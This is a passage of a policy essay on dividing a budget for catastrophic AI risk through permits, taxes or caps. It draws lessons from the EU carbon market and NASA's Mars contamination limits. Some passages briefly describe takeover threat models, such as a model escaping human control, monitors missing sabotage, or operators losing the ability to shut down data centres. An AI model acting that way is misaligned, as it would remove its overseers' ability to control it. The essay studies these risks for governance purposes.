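If the two firms can trade, the permit price settles at €80. The first firm then cuts 80 tonnes and the second cuts 20, at a total cost of €4,000. The second firm buys 30 permits for €2,400 and ends up €1,800 better off than without trading, while the first gains €450. In general, a seller earns more from selling a permit than from using it, and a buyer gets more value from a permit than it pays (Tietenberg 2003).

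How the permits are first divided affects who pays but not how much each firm cuts. If the government gave all 100 permits to the first firm, that firm would still cut 80 tonnes and would sell 80 permits to the second for €6,400. If the government auctioned the permits, it would collect €8,000, and the firms would again cut 80 and 20 tonnes. This result assumes that every tonne does the same harm, no firm is big enough to set the price, and nobody can emit without a permit.

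### The European carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System began in 2005. Power stations, heavy industry and airlines must hand over one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In the first years, governments issued too many permits and gave nearly all of them away. The first verified emissions figures revealed the surplus in spring 2006, when permits cost about €30. By the end of 2007 permits were almost worthless, because companies could not save them for the next trading period.

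Prices collapsed again after the 2008 financial crisis. Factories produced and emitted less, but the number of permits had already been set, and companies were also using cheap credits from abroad. By 2013 they held about 2 billion spare permits, roughly a year's worth of emissions, and the price had fallen below €5.

The EU's main repair was the market stability reserve, which started in 2019. Officials count the spare permits every year. In the first years, if there were more than 833 million, the rules required officials to withhold a number equal to 24 percent of the spare permits from future auctions. If there were fewer than 400 million, the rules required them to release 100 million from the reserve. In 2023 officials cancelled about 2.5 billion permits in the reserve, and the permit price passed €100 for the first time.

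Emissions under the system fell by 51 percent between 2005 and 2024, according to *German emissions nearly halved in 20 years of trading*, a notice from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. The European Commission reports a further fall of 1.3 percent in 2025 and considers the EU on track for a 62 percent cut by 2030. The market did not cause the whole decline, because governments also subsidised wind and solar power, and economic weakness caused some of the cuts. Umweltbundesamt attributes most of the 5.5 percent fall in German industrial emissions in 2025 to a weak economy.

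Free permits also produced windfall profits. A coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes for each megawatt-hour uses up €18 worth of permits when they trade at €20 a tonne. Even if the permits were free, the plant could have sold them, so it generates electricity only if the electricity price covers their value. Electricity prices therefore rose, and customers paid power companies for permits that the companies had received free.

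Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits at auction. Bidders state how many they want and at what price, and all winners pay the same clearing price. Auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before (Silva, 2026, *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%*). Many factories still get free permits, which are meant to stop them from moving abroad. AI developers with free risk permits could make the same kind of windfall, since scarcity would let them charge customers more. An auction would give that money to the public.

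Christoph's article on carbon markets and AI treats Europe's experience as encouraging because regulators tightened the cap after critics had declared the experiment dead. But the repair took six years, from the low prices of 2013 to the start of the reserve. Europe made less progress in the meantime than it could have, though governments could make up for some of that later. If a regulator issued too many permits for AI risk, developers could run a much higher chance of catastrophe before anyone corrected the mistake, particularly if the dangerous period lasts only a year or two.

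Companies also keep asking for relief. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal that would let them keep free permits for longer and use international credits from 2036. In September, the member states' governments agreed on a position for strengthening the reserve (Council of the EU, *Marktstabilitätsreserve*, 2026). However, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reports that by November the wider reform had become weak enough to put the EU's 2040 climate target at risk. AI developers would probably lobby in the same way once permits became expensive.

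### Banking, borrowing and offsets

Banking means saving unused permits for later periods, and borrowing means using later permits early. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends the theory of permit markets, recommends banking for pollutants that accumulate, because total emissions of these pollutants matter more than their timing.

Cumulative hazard is similar, because a hazard of 0.001 adds the same amount to the total in any year. Suppose a regulator issues permits for 0.001 a year for ten years, and developers use only half of them in the first five. They could bank the unused 0.0025, which would give them 0.0075 for the last five years without raising the total above 0.01. Banking would therefore reward developers for saving permits for more capable systems. A monthly limit could stop them from using all the saved permits at once.

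Banked risk permits are less reliable than banked carbon permits, though. A power company with spare permits has emitted less than it was allowed to. A developer may have spare permits only because assessors underestimated the risk from its models, in which case it has already run the risk that those permits represent. The regulator would have to cancel banked permits whenever it raised its estimate of past risk, which would make them a poor investment.

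Borrowing permits from future years is worse. A developer that uses its 2030 permits in 2027 exposes everyone to the danger immediately and promises to take less risk later. If it goes bankrupt in 2028, it can't keep that promise, and the regulator has to cut other developers' permits by the same amount or let the total risk rise.

Offsets are credits for cutting emissions outside the cap. A European steelmaker could pay for a project in China and use the credits in place of permits. To award the credits, someone has to estimate what emissions would have been without the payment, and both buyer and seller gain if the estimate is too high. The best-known failure concerned HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. HFC-23 traps more than 10,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Destroying it was so cheap, and the credits so valuable, that some factories had a reason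 to make extra refrigerant just to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

Offsets for AI risk would invite the same abuse. If a developer could earn permits by paying a rival to abandon a dangerous model, the rival could profit by announcing dangerous models it never intended to build.

A regulator could count even a genuine reduction twice. Suppose five developers each hold permits for a hazard of 0.0002 a year, and one publishes a safety method that halves everyone's hazard. If the regulator rewards that developer with new permits for the 0.0004 it cut from the others' combined hazard, and the others keep the permits they no longer need, the permitted total rises from 0.001 to 0.0014. Paying that developer in cash instead would avoid this.

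### "Risk Contracts" and the seller's doubt

The 2016 post *Risk Contracts* goes further than most climate schemes by making the seller responsible for the buyer's compliance. Before transferring part of their budget, the seller must deduct from it a conservative estimate of the probability that the buyer will break the terms. A breach counts as if it had destroyed the world. If the deduction would exhaust the budget, the seller must refuse the sale.

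Suppose developer D has a share of 0.0025 and wants to sell it to A. If D thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that A will break the contract, D must deduct 0.001 and can transfer at most 0.0015. If D puts the chance at 0.25 percent, it can transfer nothing. Few companies could show that they are more than 99.75 percent reliable, so this rule would allow very little trading. Shares would also shrink with every resale.

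That may be too strict, because most breaches would not end in catastrophe. A regulator could instead deduct the chance of a breach multiplied by the chance that a breach leads to catastrophe. If a breach had a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the deduction in the first case would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. D would still have a reason to understate its doubts, because a smaller deduction would leave it more to sell. An independent assessor would therefore have to make the estimate.

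The post applies the same rule to AI systems that build other AI systems. Each system must give its successor part of its own budget, so the budget shrinks along the chain. Suppose that every successor gets half and that one extra unit of safety work halves a system's risk. The first successor needs one extra unit, the second needs two and the tenth needs ten, which comes to 55 units over ten generations and 5,050 over a hundred. If the assumption about safety work is right, a fixed budget would require more safety work from each generation than from the last, but it would not stop the chain.

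When critics objected that nobody can measure such risks, the author replied that upper bounds would be enough and compared them with the failure rates that rocket engineers calculate for components. A commenter responded with the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 even though its risk was low according to its models. The commenter argued that pricing risk with a model leads people to take less of the risk the model includes and more of the risk it leaves out. This is a serious problem for any permit market, because traders can profit by finding risks that the assessors have missed.

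### Permits for training and for running models

Christoph proposes permits for computing power, which avoids having to put a probability on catastrophe. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them in each period. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier, so a run that uses 100 units of computing would need 50 permits with a multiplier of 0.5 and 200 with a multiplier of 2. Developers could save money by improving their safeguards to lower their multiplier, and they could sell the permits they don't need. Revenue from permit auctions would pay for audits and safety work in countries that lack them.

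This gives developers a sensible incentive, but the total risk depends on how accurate the multipliers are. Suppose the cap is 1,000 permits and evaluators halve everyone's multiplier from 1 to 0.5 because safeguards have improved. Developers may now use 2,000 units of computing instead of 1,000. If the hazard of each unit has really halved, the total hazard stays the same. If it has fallen by only a quarter, the total hazard rises by half even though every developer complies.

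Christoph compares the multipliers to the risk weights in banking, where banks need more capital for riskier assets. But before 2008 the banking rules gave low weights to highly rated mortgage securities, banks bought large amounts of them, and many of the ratings were wrong. Christoph acknowledges the danger of gaming, and also expects developers to try to split large training runs to stay below the threshold.

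Bornstein and Bedi's scheme covers running models but not training them, because they think a limit on development would be too harsh. Each company's free allowance is its past computing multiplied by a benchmark for the electricity a computation should need and by an adjustment factor. Companies that use less electricity than the benchmark can sell their surplus allowance, which would give small, efficient companies an income. Bornstein and Bedi make the allowances free partly so that companies don't move abroad.

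In the model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of computing, and its best amount of computing is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where a is the cost of each computation and k describes how quickly the gains from more computing shrink. Permits with a price b raise the cost from a to a + b. If k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company halves its computing. But the permits limit electrical power, so a company that learns to do twice as many computations per watt can do twice as many on the same permits. This suits a scheme meant to save energy and widen access. If used to limit catastrophe risk, the permits would miss the step hazard from training stronger models and could let state hazard grow as chips improved.

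### When permits are not interchangeable

*Assessment of tradable permits for air pollution* (Dolšak, 2024) compares permit markets and concludes that they don't succeed everywhere and that their design has to fit the resource and its users. Carbon dioxide is close to the ideal case for permits, because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Permits for hazard would share this property if assessors could measure hazard accurately and developers' risks were independent.

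Trade could then allow many more models for the same total hazard. In the invented example, equal shares let A build 25 models but D only three, because A's are safer. If A buys D's share, it can build 50. D could also make its models safer until its permits were worth more to use than to sell.

A unit of computing power is different, because its danger depends on who uses it and for what. The total might matter less than how much goes into one model. Suppose four developers each have permits for 100 units. If the leader buys 200 from the others, it can train a model with 300. The total is still 400 units, but one model can now use three times as much computing power as any could have without trading.

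Some proposals avoid this by limiting each model and forbidding trade, so a developer can't get round the limit by buying a rival's allowance. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building superhuman AI, calls for a hard cap on the amount of computation used for any one neural network and a limit on the rate of that computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft treaty that would ban AI systems above a computing threshold worldwide.

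Hazard permits would also stop being interchangeable if developers shared a flaw. If that flaw could cause a catastrophe through either of two systems, fixing one would achieve nothing until someone fixed the other. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, tradable limits are never the most efficient choice in cases like this, where one reduction is worth more if the other also happens. Fixed limits can do better even if permits trade at a ratio that reflects their expected harm, so Christoph's multipliers might not solve the problem.

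A regulator could issue separate permits for each kind of danger, but each new kind would have fewer traders. Montgomery describes an extreme version, in which the economist Kenneth Arrow defined a separate commodity for each combination of a type of harm, a person who causes it and a person who suffers it. Each commodity then has only one buyer and one seller, so no competition pushes the price to the right level.

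### A market with only a few developers

Thousands of European power stations and factories trade carbon permits, but only a handful of companies train frontier AI models. Hahn (1981), in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, studied permit markets with two firms and other cases in which a participant can influence the price.

In the earlier example with two firms, if the first firm receives all 100 permits and can name its price, its most profitable price is about €222, compared with the competitive price of €80. The second firm then buys only 44 permits and has to cut 56 tonnes, even though its cuts are the expensive ones. The total cost is about €7,160, more than the €6,250 that equal shares without trading would have cost. When a firm has this much power over the price, the first division of permits affects who cuts as well as who pays.

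AI developers would have another reason to misuse a permit market, because they compete with each other. Suppose D could earn $5 billion by entering the AI business, and its entry would cost A $8 billion in lost profits. A would outbid D for a permit even if it never planned to use it. An unused permit lowers the total risk, but it also protects A's position and might keep out a safer competitor. The regulator could limit how many permits one developer may hold or make unused permits expire, though expiry would prevent developers from banking permits for later use.

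A high bid would also be weak evidence that a model is worth its risk. In Gan's model of three racing labs, most of the incentive to go fast comes from the contest to be first. Removing the contest closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and a common rule when the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap when that risk is 25 percent. A lab might therefore bid high mainly to get ahead of a rival, even though customers would gain little from its being first. Power companies bidding for carbon permits usually don't have this motive.

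### Enforcement has to come first

European companies hand over permits for each year's emissions after the year ends. A company that falls short pays a fine of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and must still supply the missing permits later. This works because cutting emissions by a tonne next year can undo most of the harm from an extra tonne this year.

For AI, Christoph suggests random audits and escalating penalties, which should make it cheaper to comply than to cheat. If a developer can save $1 billion by understating its risk and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $10 billion. Such a fine might deter a rich company that expects to survive, but it would do little to deter a start-up close to bankruptcy, which couldn't pay, or a company that expects to dominate the economy if its gamble succeeds. Nobody could collect the fine after a catastrophe.

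A developer would need to hold the permits before starting a training run, and the regulator would need the power to stop the run. Because large runs need data centres, the regulator could require data centre operators to check for permits first. It could also require a large deposit, which the developer would lose if it broke the rules, even if no harm followed.

Existing arrangements are far from this. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised safety controls and audits. But Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

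### Would a price work better than a limit?

A government could also charge for each unit of emissions or risk instead of capping the total. If it knows every company's costs, the two methods are equivalent. In the two-firm example, a tax of €80 a tonne leads to the same cuts of 80 and 20 tonnes as a cap of 100 permits.

The tax and the cap have different results when the government is wrong about costs, because the tax fixes the price of emissions while the cap fixes the quantity. If cutting emissions turns out to be twice as expensive as the government expected, the firms cut only 40 and 10 tonnes under the tax, so total emissions are 150 tonnes instead of 100. Under the cap, emissions stay at 100 tonnes and the permit price doubles to €160.

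Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each is better. The advantage of prices over quantities is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of one more unit of reduction. C″ is how steeply that cost rises as reductions grow. B″ is how the benefit of one more unit changes as reductions grow, and it is normally negative because the first reductions usually do the most good. The regulator should fix the quantity if Δ is negative, which happens when the benefit of another unit falls more steeply than its cost rises.

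With B″ = −1 and C″ = 3, prices have an advantage of σ²/9. With B″ = −3 and C″ = 1, quantities have an advantage of σ², nine times as large. Weitzman similarly concludes from the general formula that prices can be a disastrous choice more often than quantities can, so a cautious planner who is unsure of the slopes may prefer quantities. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the choice unless it is related to uncertainty about the costs.

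One of his examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. Offering a price for flights would be worse, because too few planes might turn up and people would die. Another example is a river that becomes unfit for swimming once pollution reaches a certain level.

One year's carbon dioxide emissions are small compared with the cumulative total, so each tonne emitted in that year does about the same damage. Over a year, this favours a tax over a fixed quantity. The case for a fixed quantity is stronger over several decades, when emissions can add up enough to change the global temperature.

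Part of Weitzman's reasoning favours a price for AI risk too. If a catastrophe would cause a fixed loss, the expected loss is proportional to its probability. Raising the probability from 1.0 to 1.1 percent is then as bad as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, so the harm from added risk doesn't jump at a ceiling of 1 percent. The severity of the catastrophe is a reason to charge a very high price, but by itself it isn't a reason to fix the quantity of risk.

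However, the price would have to be very high. A commenter on *Risk Contracts* mentions a value of $3 million per life from a book by the American judge Richard Posner. If a catastrophe killed all 8.3 billion people, the loss at that value would be about $25 quadrillion, without counting future generations. The charge for one of A's models, with a hazard of 0.0001, would be about $2.5 trillion. No developer would pay that, so the tax would work as a ban. A tax low enough for developers to pay would have to be based on a much lower value per life.

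Other features of frontier AI favour a firm limit:

- A tax would probably fall on computing power, since a government can measure it, and the danger may rise sharply once a model has enough of it to escape human control. The benefit of staying below that level would then be steeply curved, as with the polluted river.
- Several developers may value the next training run at about the same enormous sum. A fee slightly below that sum would stop none of them, while a fee slightly above it would stop them all. In the formula, this is a very small C″, which makes the wrong price very costly.
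- Prices do best with many producers whose costs vary independently, because a single price leads the cheapest ones to cut most. With B″ = −3 and C″ = 1, the advantage of quantities disappears with three fully independent producers. If their costs rise and fall together, it remains however many there are. Frontier developers are few and use similar methods.

A further difficulty is that developers may disagree about the risk. Gan cites research showing that taxes are inadequate when they do. A cap on computing power would apply equally to developers that fear the danger and those that think it is imaginary.

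### A fee on training

One example of a price is the training fee that Sammet and Wale drafted at an AI governance hackathon. The fee is proportional to the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training computation grows roughly with the same product, so the fee is close to a tax on computing power. They set the rate so that the fee for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, would be $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of training it. The fee for a small model that detects skin cancer would be almost nothing.

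Because the fee is proportional, a developer can't reduce it by training on the same data in several stages. The paper also discusses a fee that rises steeply near a dangerous size, but proposes the simpler version because nobody knows exactly where that size is. If a new method reached the same ability with half the parameters, the proportional fee would only halve, but a steep one might almost vanish.

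A commenter objected that AI differs from carbon in who does the harm. A thousand drivers do a thousand times as much harm as one, but the first company to train a more capable model may cause most of the danger, and later companies with similar models may add much less. The commenter suggested charging developers only for models close to the current best, or requiring permission from an international body for any model that exceeds it. Permission seemed more practical because perhaps fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning the race.

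That objection is convincing for the frontier, where an official could examine each training run. It is less convincing for the many companies that adapt or run weaker models, because examining all of them would be expensive and a mistake about any one would matter less. A fee could discourage careless use by these companies without setting a limit on total risk.

Taxes can also be useful alongside a limit. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list three purposes: discouraging harm, sharing out costs and gains, and paying for oversight. They note that governments already know how to collect taxes and that the US Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority. But they warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, and they see taxation as an addition to other rules. Gan notes that Jones, whose model of AI and extinction risk weighs growth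 against survival, has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

Governments sometimes combine the two methods by promising to sell extra permits whenever the price reaches a set level. This protects companies from very high costs, but it turns the cap into a tax at that level. The extra tonnes of carbon may be an acceptable compromise, but a regulator that did the same with catastrophe risk would be selling permission to exceed the ceiling just when developers most wanted to go faster. A minimum auction price avoids this problem because it can only reduce the number of permits sold.

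## Can the risk be measured well enough to be divided?

To divide a budget, a regulator has to know how large it is and how much of it each party uses. For carbon dioxide, the size of the budget is much harder to estimate than each party's emissions, while for AI risk both the total and each party's share are hard to estimate.

### Counting emissions

Governments calculate most carbon dioxide emissions from fuel records. They multiply the weight of each fuel burned by the fraction that is carbon, then by 44/12, because a molecule of carbon dioxide weighs 44 units and its carbon atom weighs 12. A tonne of coal that is 70 percent carbon produces about 2.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The records mostly exist already because companies sell fuel and governments tax it.

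The Global Carbon Budget puts the uncertainty in the world's fossil emissions at about 5 percent. Figures for a single country can be further off. In 2015 Zhu Liu and colleagues estimated that China had emitted 14 percent less in 2013 than other inventories showed, largely because Chinese coal contains less carbon than the standard tables list. Estimates of emissions from clearing forests can be wrong by half.

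These errors are small compared with the disagreement over fairness. Switching from grandfathering to historical responsibility lowered the American share of the 2°C budget by more than 430 billion tonnes, while a 5 percent error in past American emissions would change the share under historical responsibility by only about 20 billion tonnes.

AI developers can't measure the hazard they create directly or calculate it from records, as they could calculate carbon emissions from fuel use, so someone has to estimate it. There is one good precedent for dividing an estimated quantity among countries.

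### A risk budget for Mars

From the late 1950s, scientists worried that spacecraft would carry microbes to Mars. Microbes that grew there could destroy any Martian life or leave biologists unable to tell it from contamination from Earth. The contamination would be irreversible because microbes multiply. In *Contamination of Mars*, Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) pointed out that if nothing limited its growth, a single organism dividing once a month could make microbes as dense in Martian soil as in Earth's in under a decade.

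NASA first tried to eliminate the risk of contaminating other worlds with microbes from Earth. In October 1959 Abe Silverstein, its director of space flight programs, ordered staff to sterilise every payload that might hit one. But treatment harsh enough to kill every microbe can ruin sensitive equipment, and even hospital sterilisation leaves some microbes alive. NASA soon settled for making contamination improbable, according to *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a history of NASA's planetary protection programmes.

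The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, set numerical limits at a meeting in Florence in May 1964. The chance that a lander carried even a single living organism had to be below 1 in 10,000. An unsterilised spacecraft could fly past or orbit Mars if its chance of accidentally hitting the planet was no more than 3 in 100,000.

COSPAR based these limits on a model by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. In simplified form, it is

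chance of contamination = landers × organisms released per lander × chance that an organism grows and spreads + other spacecraft × chance of an accidental impact

Sagan and Coleman wanted a 99.9 percent chance that scientists could complete 1,200 successful experiments on Mars before contaminating it. That left a total risk of 1 in 1,000, which they split equally between landers and other spacecraft. They assumed 30 flybys and orbiters, and a 1 in 100 chance that an organism on the surface would grow and spread.

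The number of landers was a weak point. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, the plan was for 60 landers, which could carry 20 experiments each, or 1,200 in total. But Sagan and Coleman also assumed that only about one experiment in ten would work and find suitable conditions, and that one lander in ten would fail after landing. Each lander would complete 1.8 experiments on average, so 1,200 successes would take about 670 landers.

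*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, written after a NASA meeting in December 1965, made this objection. It calculated that COSPAR's limits implied about 555 lander launches, an unrealistic number for roughly a decade of exploration. With 30 landers, the total risk would have been the same if each had a 1.7 in 1,000 chance of carrying an organism, 17 times what COSPAR allowed. The United States landed only two spacecraft on Mars before 1988. An AI regulator who divided a total risk among future training runs would also need to forecast the number of runs, and could be wrong by as much.

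### When the limit became a limit

Sources disagree about when COSPAR adopted the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. In *Planetary Quarantine*, Lawrence Hall dates it to a 1964 resolution, and his account carries some weight because he worked on the programme at NASA. But the resolution, as quoted by the National Academies, contains only the two limits for individual spacecraft. In 1967, Sagan and colleagues described COSPAR's recommendations in the same way and treated 1 in 1,000 as an input to the model.

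The figure dates from 1964. A COSPAR subcommittee recommended it as a standard for all countries in May 1966, and NASA adopted it in September 1967. COSPAR itself set the formal ceiling in 1969, when it agreed to a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 that a planet would be contaminated during the period of biological exploration, which was to end in 1988.

The confusion matters because the two limits apply to different things. The older limit, 1 in 10,000, covered the chance of an organism being aboard one lander, while the newer one, 1 in 1,000, covered the chance that all missions together would contaminate the planet. Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* treats the move from one to the other as a tenfold change in a single limit. Only the newer limit was a budget in the sense of an AI risk budget.

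### Sharing it out

COSPAR divided the 1 in 1,000 risk among the countries that launched spacecraft. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries together received 1.2 in 10,000. The two countries with planetary programmes got 88 percent of the total, a split that resembles grandfathering with a reserve for newcomers.

Each country then split its share among its own missions. In the United States, NASA's planetary quarantine officer based the split on the type of mission and the number of similar ones that NASA expected to fly. In Hall's list, Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, has a limit of 4.5 in 100,000. The method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers, because landers needed expensive decontamination, while flybys and orbiters could often comply by using reliable guidance equipment.

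NASA's two Viking spacecraft, launched to Mars in 1975, were first allowed a risk of 7.2 in 100,000 each. The quarantine officer later raised this to 1 in 10,000 each, or 2 in 10,000 combined, because earlier Mariner missions had succeeded. NASA was in effect reusing risk it had already survived, which is the refilling argument about AI risk budgets on a small scale. This did little harm because the combined increase was only about 0.6 in 10,000 and there were few missions.

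### Estimating Viking's risk

To show that a mission complied, engineers estimated how many microbes would be aboard at launch. They multiplied that number by the chances that a microbe would survive the journey, reach the surface, get out of the spacecraft alive and grow.

NASA ran elaborate experiments to measure the earlier steps. Engineers put bacteria into rocket engines, fired the engines into a test chamber and counted the survivors. They also shot tiny iron particles at contaminated spacecraft materials at about 9 kilometres a second, to see whether micrometeoroids could knock living microbes loose.

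Even the number of microbes aboard was uncertain. Meltzer reports that estimates for microbes sealed inside materials or between joined surfaces ranged from fewer than one to more than 1,000 per cubic centimetre. A lander like Viking might have carried 100,000 microbes or a billion, a difference that changed the heating time it needed by more than 20 hours. NASA's standard test counts the colonies that grow from a heated sample within three days. The National Academies warn that methods that rely on growing microbes can miss up to 99 percent of a population.

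North, Judd and Pezier (1974), in *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, estimated the risk at 6 in a million for each Viking lander, about a sixteenth of the lander's limit. They improved on earlier work by treating each route to the soil separately. They gave a microbe that the landing pressed into the ground a 2.8 in 100,000 chance of growing. A microbe that erosion freed from the spacecraft would have to survive a dust storm, and its chance was 100 times smaller.

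The estimate rested on expert judgement, and the three also estimated how much new information might change it. They found a chance of a few percent that it would rise above the 1 in 10,000 limit, and an even chance that it would fall below 1 in a million. NASA could accept that uncertainty because the estimate was so far below the limit. The same uncertainty would have been a much bigger problem for a mission just under its limit.

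Experiments also could not rule out an overlooked route of contamination. In *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, Chamberlain (1967) listed the ways a planned Mars mission, a forerunner of Viking, could contaminate the planet, from leaking propellant to pieces of a broken-up orbiter. He conceded that the chance of having missed an important one might exceed the tiny probabilities NASA was allocating. Tests that could confirm such probabilities would be "hopelessly long" and costly. He still thought the exercise was worth doing as a guide for engineers, but not as proof that they had met the limit.

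AI assessors would face both difficulties too. They could break a catastrophe into steps, such as a model forming a dangerous aim, monitors missing it, the model escaping and people failing to regain control. Testers can measure some of these, for instance by planting sabotage and counting how often monitors catch it. But if the last step could have a probability anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, the product of the steps' probabilities is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, however well they measure the other steps.

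### Did Soviet landings use up the budget?

In 1967 Murray, Davies and Eckman argued in *Planetary Contamination II* that American policy had to account for Soviet spacecraft. Zond 2 might already have hit Mars, and American scientists knew little about how Soviet engineers sterilised their equipment. No restriction the United States placed on itself could reduce the chance of contamination below the level the Soviets had already created. The three proposed that the United States estimate how many living microbes past and future Soviet missions would deliver, and allow itself a fixed fraction of that number.

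The competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks rely on the same reasoning half a century later. Sagan and colleagues replied by analogy that if the person in front of you throws a lighted match into a dry forest, you may not throw in a handful of your own, because the first match might go out and one of yours might start a fire.

They also explained how earlier landings should affect precautions. If Mars may already be contaminated, protecting it is worth somewhat less, and a proportionate cut in effort could be reasonable. If there is a 10 percent chance that Soviet microbes are already growing there, for example, American precautions keep 90 percent of their former value, which justifies only a slight relaxation. Murray and his co-authors would instead have let the permitted number of American microbes rise with the number of Soviet ones, so Soviet failures to prevent contamination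 would have justified looser American precautions.

Sagan and colleagues preferred to improve Soviet practice. They suggested sharing American sterilisation technology, even sending the Soviets batteries that could withstand the heat, and hoped that a credible American policy would encourage the Soviets to take more care. Theirs was the stronger argument, and it is for AI too, because nearly all the value of avoiding a catastrophe remains until it happens.

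A shared total still required the other countries to cut back if one exceeded its fraction, and COSPAR had no power to make them.

### Why COSPAR dropped the numbers

The scheme broke down over estimates of the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars. Sagan and Coleman had used 1 in 100 as the chance that it would grow and spread. In 1970 the US National Academy of Sciences' Space Science Board recommended 1 in 10,000 for growth. After the Viking landings, a 1978 report gave 1 in 10 million for the polar caps and less than 1 in 10 billion for most of the surface. According to the National Academies, estimates varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978.

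A budget can't work if an estimate changes by that much. Suppose a mission may run a 1 in 10,000 risk of contaminating the planet. If each released organism has a 1 in 100 chance of growing, the mission may release 0.01 organisms on average. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, it may release a million. The mission would need strict sterilisation in the first case and almost none in the second, even though the risk limit is the same.

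Some of the fall in these figures came from new evidence. The Viking landers found signs of a strong oxidant in the soil but no organic matter, and no liquid water turned up. Still, the scientists who supplied the figures had little faith in them. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) quotes the Space Science Board's committee: "The assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate." The committee thought there was no chance of growth on the outer planets, and it supplied a value of less than 1 in 100 trillion only because NASA had committed itself to showing compliance mathematically.

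By then the scheme was also hard to run. Every new project negotiated its own values, and many asked for exemptions. Each mission's share still depended on a forecast of how many others would fly, while NASA had postponed its next Mars missions until the 1990s. Barengoltz and colleagues proposed abandoning the probabilities, and COSPAR accepted a new policy in 1984.

The new policy sorts missions by their destination and by what they will do there. Missions to places of no biological interest have no requirements, and some others need only paperwork. Spacecraft that fly past or orbit Mars need measures such as clean assembly rooms and paths that would miss the planet if controllers lost contact. Landers must meet limits on the microbes they carry, and missions that return to Earth have the strictest rules.

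Under later versions of this policy, a Mars lander may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, or about 30 if it will look for living organisms. The policy still uses some probabilities where engineers can calculate them. For example, an orbiter must have at least a 99 percent chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and at least a 95 percent chance of staying there for 50. Inspectors can check a spore count without agreeing on whether the spores would grow, but the National Academies note that any such limit still contains an unstated assumption about growth.

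COSPAR gave up the shared total in exchange for this, so national fractions no longer had a purpose. Twenty landers with 300,000 spores each comply just as one does, even though together they bring twenty times as many spores.

Barengoltz and colleagues thought the old scheme had served well for years, and it did give NASA a reason to sterilise Viking thoroughly. But it is weaker evidence that rivals can accept a divided risk, because the shares hardly constrained anyone. North and colleagues estimated that the two Viking landers together used less than 3 percent of the American share. AI developers under a 1 percent risk ceiling could be competing for every part of it.

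### Asking outside assessors

The AI Futures Project proposes that governments appoint several outside organisations to estimate the risk each AI company poses over a coming period. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare it with a limit. The group gives 1 percent a month as an example.

The method of averaging matters a great deal when estimates differ widely. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The ordinary average is 3.7 percent, well over the limit, almost entirely because of the highest estimate. The median is 1 percent, which is within it. An ordinary average guards against complacent assessors but lets one pessimist stop a company. The median prevents this, but a company could then pass by persuading any two of the three assessors that its risk is low.

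Current estimates differ by more than that. In a forecasting tournament reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3 percent. Amodei and Hinton give much higher figures, and the AI Futures Project's 18-month example uses 75 percent.

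These figures cover different events and periods, so they don't all contradict each other, but a regulator would still have to choose among them. If the superforecasters' figure is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the world would take about 200 years to use up a 1 percent budget, compared with four days at the average rate in the AI Futures Project's example.

This disagreement would shrink if assessors agreed on what counts as the catastrophe. The AI Futures Project considers late signs of an AI takeover, such as more than a billion deaths, and early ones, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre. It prefers early signs because a government may have lost the power to respond by the time a late one appears, but it admits they are vaguer and harder to agree on.

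Assessors could be more useful for dividing a budget than for setting it. Suppose one assessor puts the hazard at 0.0001 for a model from developer A and 0.0008 for a model from developer D, while another thinks both figures should be ten times higher. They disagree about whether either model is acceptable, but agree that D's is eight times as dangerous. That ratio is enough to decide that, with equal shares of the budget, A may build eight models for every one that D builds. It isn't enough to decide how large the shares should be, which is needed to keep the probability of catastrophe below a ceiling.

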